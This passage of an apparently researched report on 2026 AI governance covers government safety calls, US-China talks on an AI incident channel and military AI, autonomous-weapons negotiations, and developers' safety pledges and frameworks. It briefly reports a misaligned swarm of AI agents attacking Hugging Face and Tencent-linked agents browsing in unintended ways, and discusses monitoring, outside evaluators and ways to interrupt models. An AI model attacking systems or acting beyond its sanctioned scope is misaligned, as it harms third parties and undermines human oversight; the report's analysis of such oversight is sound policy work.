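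Governments could also have commercial motives for backing safety texts. France has Mistral AI, and Canada had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere. Both companies signed the Paris Call alongside their governments. A country with a smaller developer may want common rules to hold back larger American rivals, or to make customers trust its own company more. A government with this motive would still be useful to an agreement, much as DuPont was in the ozone negotiations.

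An empty cell in the table can be misleading. Britain signed neither safety text in 2026, but it plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, and may prefer to keep its support for an agreement it can lead. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) says the two countries will work on common standards, share sensitive information and explore joint evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came three days after the Paris meeting and includes AI security and international governance. In Paris, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also supported closer exchanges on risk assessment, while stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

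The simplest explanation for many signatures is that governments gave up almost nothing by signing. A government that signed the September call could show worried voters that it was acting, without passing a law or spending any money. It risked irritating Washington, but 19 other countries shared that risk. These signatures are therefore weak evidence of what governments would give up for a real agreement.

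### Institutes, UN bodies and who pays for them

The network of government institutes has outlasted the summits' focus on safety. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The members compare ways of testing models and have carried out joint tests.

The purpose of the international network of AI safety institutes has narrowed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. That June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing continues, and the Paris signatories plan to use the network's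 work in their common framework.

Four of the network's members (Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States) signed neither safety text in 2026. They can still cooperate on testing because each gains from better methods and gives up very little. In coalition theory terms, the network is close to self-enforcing, but it requires so little of its members that its survival does not show that the same governments could agree to restrain their developers.

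Each government pays for its own institute. Britain began with £100 million in 2023, and the American institute received about $10 million in its first full year. Better testing methods are partly a best-effort good, because one rich institute can develop them for everyone. The funding gap therefore matters less than it would for a limit on dangerous models. Poorer countries have to rely on tests that others design, and Kenya was the only African country among the founders. Karadeglija reports that Canada is also spending $150 million on Yoshua Bengio's attempt to build safer AI.

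In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel released a brief on safety and loss of control on the day of the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

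The General Assembly asked the UN secretariat to support both bodies from existing resources, so they compete with the UN's other work. The United States, which most clearly opposed the panel, is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any country. The panel has broad political support but depends partly on this money. It can help governments agree on the facts, which matters if the obstacle to agreement is how they perceive the threat, but it has no power to inspect a developer.

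### From signature to compliance

A signature shows what a government was willing to say when it signed. In early December 2026 the Paris Call was less than four weeks old, too recent to judge whether its signatories would keep their promises. The September call would be hard to judge however much time passed, because a single meeting could fulfil a promise to "explore creating" an institution.

Signatories might behave well for reasons that have little to do with having signed. Eight of the 20 countries in the September call belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. If developers do more testing in those countries, the law is the more likely cause. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports criticism from Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German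 campaign group. He argues that Europe and the United States could use existing laws against the companies now, while a global agreement would take years to negotiate. His argument has some merit, but European law protects people outside Europe only if developers make the same changes everywhere.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that nothing was wrong with the content of the Paris Call, but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. Outsiders could check some of its promises by seeing whether the public repository contains results for every major model, whether each government has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and whether any has changed its law on damage abroad. Shared incident reports are harder to check, because a government that receives none could have either careful developers or secretive ones.

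Governments can also take the steps described in these texts without signing them. Britain signed neither call, but its institute tests frontier models before release, and many signatories have no institute able to do so. A fair comparison would have to record what each signatory required of developers before and after it signed, and what similar non-signatories required over the same period.

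## Agreements between the United States and China, and on military AI

The United States and China stayed out of the September call and the Paris Call, but they negotiated with each other about AI in 2026. When President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

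### The Washington summit

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent wanted an "incident line" between the two governments. The next step would be shared protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups. Neither country gains from these dangers, so they are an easy place to start cooperating.

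After Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September, both governments stated in writing that they had set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both measures, as does the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l* (2026). The fact sheet adds that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which the Chinese list omits. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

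Neither document limits what either country may build. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents, weeks after Trump*.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In mid-November Bessent said the two sides would use the coming talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would cover misuse, VOA reported.

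Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

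| What they agreed | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, speaking to reporters | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Not in Xinhua's report |

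The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't mention weapons. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts*, no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. So far, the military understanding is known only from one American official's account of what the two leaders said to each other.

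Bessent also gave three versions of the agreement. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. That rule might forbid the guns that warships already carry to fire automatically at incoming missiles when a crew may be too slow. He then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which would allow the guns. Later he said that nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement, a rule that a general could satisfy by approving a campaign and letting machines pick every target.

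The two governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Meanwhile, the United States is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of military AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), and nothing in Bessent's account would prevent this.

### What each government wants

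Trump treats the American lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. After the Washington summit he said that the lead was a year or more, and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" or opening up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. He does not object to guardrails as such, but fears that they could leave the country in a "deep second position", Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. After Shenzhen he said he was open to moderate regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

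Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that confidence in America's lead also gives Trump more room to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In one of the race models, a leader that is far ahead would gladly join a mutual pause because it expects to win afterwards. Trump draws the opposite conclusion, perhaps because he doubts that China would pause or that the lead would survive a pause.

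Xi has been asking for coordination, and in July he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, The Straits Times reports, so his call is not an offer to stop AI development. A freeze at present levels would keep China second. The United States, for its part, refuses limits that might cost it the lead.

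On 16 November, a day after the San Francisco Declaration and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations on* (2026). Bessent saw no contradiction, because in his view the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He thought American laboratories had to stay ahead because they were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

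The chip rules and the safety talks affect each other. If China catches up more slowly, the United States has more time to respond to a secret breach, which would make an agreement safer for Washington to sign. But China would have less reason to preserve a balance that it resents. The rules also encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and Bessent said they were already ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence. The fewer chips China buys from American companies, the less inspectors can learn from sales records about its computing power.

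### Whether the incident channel works

Reuters' sources said the channel was not yet operational by 16 November and that officials were relying on direct contact between senior people. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't report that the channel has opened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

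They also need to define an incident. In October, security researchers reported a "fleet" of AI agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, seeking information from a map app. Tencent said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. The channel is probably meant for events like this, but this one may be too minor to justify a call between governments. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December are harder to classify. Nothing had gone wrong, so a definition limited to accidents would exclude them, and American officials would have an obvious reason to prefer that definition.

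A communication channel between the United States and China could help if one side mistook an accident for an attack. According to a text hosted by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, major powers mistrust each other, so either side could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. But a phone call is of limited help, because an attacker could also call and claim that the attack was an accident.

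Suppose that American officials find Chinese AI agents in a power company's network and think there is a 30% chance of a deliberate attack. They expect Beijing to call and deny it 90% of the time if the intrusion was an accident, and 60% of the time if it was an attack. After a call, the chance of an attack falls only to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%.

Now suppose the caller also shuts down the agents and hands over their records, which an attacker would do only 10% of the time. The chance falls to about 5%. If nobody calls, it rises to 63%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds as long as an innocent government is more likely to call than a guilty one. A working protocol therefore needs to specify what evidence comes with a warning. It also needs someone to answer, because silence is more alarming when a line is open than when none exists.

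Communication between the United States and China has broken down before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, neither that channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of American government.

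Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could settle the channel's details there, but tariffs may take up much of the meeting, since AsiaOne reports that they will probably decide on the import duty cuts and the future of the tariff truce then.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two countries have one older, better-documented understanding on military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both reported this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate.

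The United States and China discussed the subject again in November 2026, this time with Russia. Officials from the three countries consulted on AI in nuclear command systems before their leaders met in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*. At the meeting, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

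A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control should need little enforcement, because no president wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without permission, whatever the rival does. The temptation to automate comes from fear of a surprise attack that kills the leadership before it can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, for that situation. Countries with smaller arsenals have more to fear from such an attack, and in 2023 the US Defence Department estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads, compared with the 1,770 that the United States deployed. China, the more exposed power, may therefore have the stronger reason to automate, and a general promise of human control does not reduce its fear of a surprise attack.

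### Summits and a declaration on military AI

Wider efforts on military AI began with a series of summits on its responsible use. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a brief call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and both the United States and China declined. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

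The A Coruña principles are modest. They affirm human responsibility for AI weapons and recommend testing, training, clear chains of command and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead.

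If Bessent's account is right, Trump accepted from Xi much the same idea of human responsibility that his government had declined to endorse in Spain nine months earlier. That suggests Washington objects less to the principle than to accepting it from a large international meeting, which would fit Trump's attacks on "globalist" regulation. An oral understanding with one rival is also much easier to reinterpret than 20 written principles.

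The United States had earlier launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at The Hague in 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and does not ban any weapons. Its first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states began endorsing in November 2023 omits this.

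### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 42 states declared it a good enough basis for negotiations. If the members agree on the elements, states would still have to negotiate a treaty.

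The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

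These resolutions called for reports and consultations, not a ban, which partly explains the large majorities. The United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025, after a new administration took office, though nothing suggests that autonomous weapons had become less dangerous to Americans.

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline they will almost certainly miss. In November 2026 he was still calling the weapons politically unacceptable and asking for a ban, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026).

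### States that fear these weapons and states that build them

More than 120 states support negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Many are in Latin America, Africa and the Caribbean, and few make advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel, which do make them, voted against the General Assembly's resolution in December 2025. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. For example, a weapon meets its definition only if nobody can stop it once it has started.

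A state's support for a ban on autonomous weapons does not depend only on how exposed it is to them. Costa Rica and Austria, two of the most active supporters of a treaty, are in little danger of attack by anyone's drones and would give up almost nothing under a ban. Ukraine faces Russian drones almost every night and is among the most exposed countries in the world, yet it is rapidly developing its own autonomous drones because it needs them to defend itself. South Korea, which faces a hostile neighbour with a far larger army, hosted the Seoul summit, and both it and Ukraine endorsed the principles at A Coruña. In doing so, they accepted rules on how to use the weapons but did not agree to give them up.

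Exposure to an enemy's AI weapons therefore makes a state want the enemy to disarm, but also want such weapons itself in case the enemy does not. A state that fears an engineered pathogen does not face this dilemma, because having its own pathogen would not protect it.

### Why rivals might accept a narrow rule

In 1972, during their arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to prevent accidents between their warships, which had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and specified how they should signal their intentions. It did not limit the number of ships in either navy, and it lasted for the rest of the Cold War.

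Neither navy stood to gain from a collision that started a war, so each had a reason to comply even if the other sometimes didn't. But a state that secretly broke a limit on AI capability could gain a lasting advantage over a state that complied. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that will want near certainty that the other side is complying before he accepts a limit, but he can agree to an incident channel on much weaker assurances.

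A rule requiring human involvement can put a state at a greater disadvantage than a channel can, because humans are slow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. A side that waits for an officer's approval when the other doesn't may lose the battle. The word "major" could keep the rule acceptable by limiting it to decisions where avoiding a mistake matters more than saving a few minutes. But this also limits the protection the rule offers, since an autonomous drone strike on a village may not count as major to either government.

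### How the two countries could check it

Sailors could see whether the other ship was aiming its guns, but nobody outside a command centre can see whether an officer or a program approved a strike. Even an officer's approval may involve little judgment, because an officer who has to approve 100 strikes an hour has 36 seconds for each. Liao warns that, without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a program's recommendations.

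The incident channel would be the easiest part to check, because both sides can test it. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent test messages every hour. The United States and China could also rehearse a fictional incident and time how long the report takes to reach someone with the authority to act.

On human involvement, the United States and China could begin by exchanging lists of the decisions that each reserves for people, with the rank of the person who decides and the minimum time allowed for the decision. That would expose disagreements over what counts as a "major" decision before a crisis. Each military could then keep records of who approved what, and give the other a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that doesn't reveal their contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. After a disputed strike, the accused side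 could show the other the relevant record, and the other could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the record since the fingerprint was shared.

A government could still record an approval that no human gave, or leave some systems out of its records. But it would have to do this before it knew which strike the other side would dispute, and it would depend on the silence of every officer whose name it used.

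## What AI developers have promised and kept

Employees of a few companies decide when to train a frontier model, how to test it and whether to release it, whatever governments agree. These companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have had time to check some of those promises.

### What a developer stands to lose

A dangerous model can harm a state's people, hospitals and banks, but its developer suffers mainly when courts or governments penalize it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they say chatbots encouraged, and that a jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. Governments can also force a developer to withdraw a model. Days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it,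 citing national security.

These losses have a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could compensate victims for that much damage, and victims abroad would first have to prove whose model caused it.

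Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale mentions possible existential risks to humanity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Investors who read this warning can buy something else, but a hospital in Nairobi faces the same risk whether or not it ever does business with Anthropic.

A developer that waits while its rivals release new models can also lose customers. A reputation for safety offsets some of this loss. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a reputation can attract customers, partners and skilled staff, and give a company more influence over future rules. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to prevent scandals that would be linked to them, but much weaker ones to prevent harm that is distant or hard to trace.

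### The White House pledges of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on capabilities and risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checks what each company published before the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one.

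The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This promise matters a great deal to outsiders because a developer can't enforce its safeguards on a stolen copy. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies hadn't promised to describe how they protect their weights, and a detailed description might help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models.

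The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so nobody has a better record than this one. The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed what companies did, since a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same credit as one that started testing because of its pledge.

### The Seoul promises and the newest scores

Around the Seoul summit of 2024, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had published no framework, including all three Chinese ones.

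*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best clause for each criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods explains only part of the low scores.

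The study measured companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. It also weakened its framework. In February 2025 it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them.

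California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annual revenue is approaching $70 billion, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Such a law may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

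The newest scores come from the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026, its panel of seven experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The grades cover safety practice in general, from testing to whistleblower policies. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety score and grade, July 2026 |
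|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | No framework | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | No | No framework | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | 0.33 (F) |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to its practice. Mistral signed and came last, while Alibaba didn't sign and scored almost the same as Z.ai, which did. Four companies' grades fell since the previous edition and one rose, though two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for some of the change. The panel relied mostly on public information, so a company that discloses little scores badly whatever it does in private.

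The most demanding promise AI developers made was to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned that pledge. All four have also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

Companies have sometimes made sacrifices to keep a commitment. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, which it feared could include autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But when an interviewer later asked about the model's possible role in an American strike on a school in Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know how the military had used it. In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily held back its Astra 6.1 model, which had failed internal safety tests, though delaying one release is a much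 smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says the company could then "adjust accordingly", as long as this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allows weaker security for a model whose abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025 referred to rivals' models in a similar way, though several did so only implicitly.

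In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause dangerous AI development. It argued that if one developer stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard in February. Anthropic turned some costly measures, such as a demanding standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

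Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who worked on the early policies, defends it. It argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the hope was for company policies to become a minimum standard for regulation. That may be a fair account of the intention, but governments can no longer count on Anthropic to stop alone.

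A conditional promise can still support cooperation. A company that promises to hold back only if others do need not fear being the only one that waits. By making the promise, it also warns rivals that they won't keep an advantage gained by cutting corners on safety. In one of the race models, two parties that are each willing to hold back if the other does can settle into a lasting mutual pause.

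The trouble is that a company has to know what its rivals are doing. Suppose that five companies each have a one-in-ten chance, in a given year, of wrongly concluding that a rival has weaker safeguards. The chance that at least one of them relaxes its own by mistake is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

After that, the other four would be right to believe that a rival has weaker safeguards. (The numbers are only an illustration.) Mistakes about rivals are likely because companies keep some safeguards secret and find it hard to measure even their own models' abilities.

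Williams and colleagues also doubt that a second unsafe model adds little risk. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. Two models with different strengths can be more useful to an attacker than either alone. And if each company accepts a small increase in risk because a rival already has, the increases add up.

A company that starts with strong safeguards and relaxes them only after a proven breach gives its rivals a reason to comply. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for a possible slowdown or pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, their support was conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause, so all three could keep their word without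 anyone pausing.

### Amodei's plan

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei tried to get past this problem by calling for slower progress in capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a misaligned group of agents could do. "Pacing", as he calls it, would let training continue but give companies time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had.

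The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to what an employee has. Then developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours.

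Giving evaluators access slows a company very little, which helps explain why Anthropic could offer it alone. According to The Indian Express, Amodei opposes a slowdown by American companies while Chinese ones are free to continue, and he wants stricter controls on chip exports to China. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps move on to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

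### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On the morning of 29 September, President Trump promised not to limit AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day, he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

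Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four commitments for companies that build frontier models:

- They monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that it doesn't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
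- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. NDTV Profit reports that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

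The commitments carry no penalties, but they are still useful because they fill gaps in the companies' own frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, seven, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, had no provision for internal audit. Nine scored 10% or less for having a board committee that oversees risk. If the signatories do what they agreed, several will have checks they had never promised before.

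The accord doesn't affect how fast anyone develops AI. Its signatories could hardly have agreed on a pace, since Amodei wants a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down fears of runaway AI.

In November, the developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, Libnanews reports. A working way to interrupt a model would protect outsiders more directly than another layer of auditing. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and Mistral did the reverse, so no single set of promises yet covers all the leading Western developers.

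### Evaluators inside the companies

In Amodei's plan, the evaluators come from outside groups such as METR. The Indian Express reports that they get desks, access badges, company laptops and most of the permissions that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Their job is to check that the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, to report incidents, and to assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

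How much this helps outsiders depends on what the evaluators can publish. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Even a delay in publication could matter a lot if a report concerned a model already in use.

If the same evaluators work inside several companies, they might also help with the conditional clauses by telling each company whether another's safeguards are comparable, without revealing how those safeguards work. This would prevent some companies from relaxing their own safeguards by mistake. But unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, these evaluators need a company's invitation. A developer that dislikes a report could presumably find a more agreeable evaluator next time. Amodei wants governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, which would make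 that harder.

### How to measure a limit

Amodei's plan includes limits on the pace of progress, and companies would need a way to measure that pace. Their own frameworks offer little help. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what they mean.

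A conditional promise needs an agreed measure before anyone can tell whether its condition has been met. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. By September, it referred only to "historical rates". An outsider could at least try to check progress against the February figure, but could hardly prove a breach of the September wording.

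### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They want to represent paying customers across the country and argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

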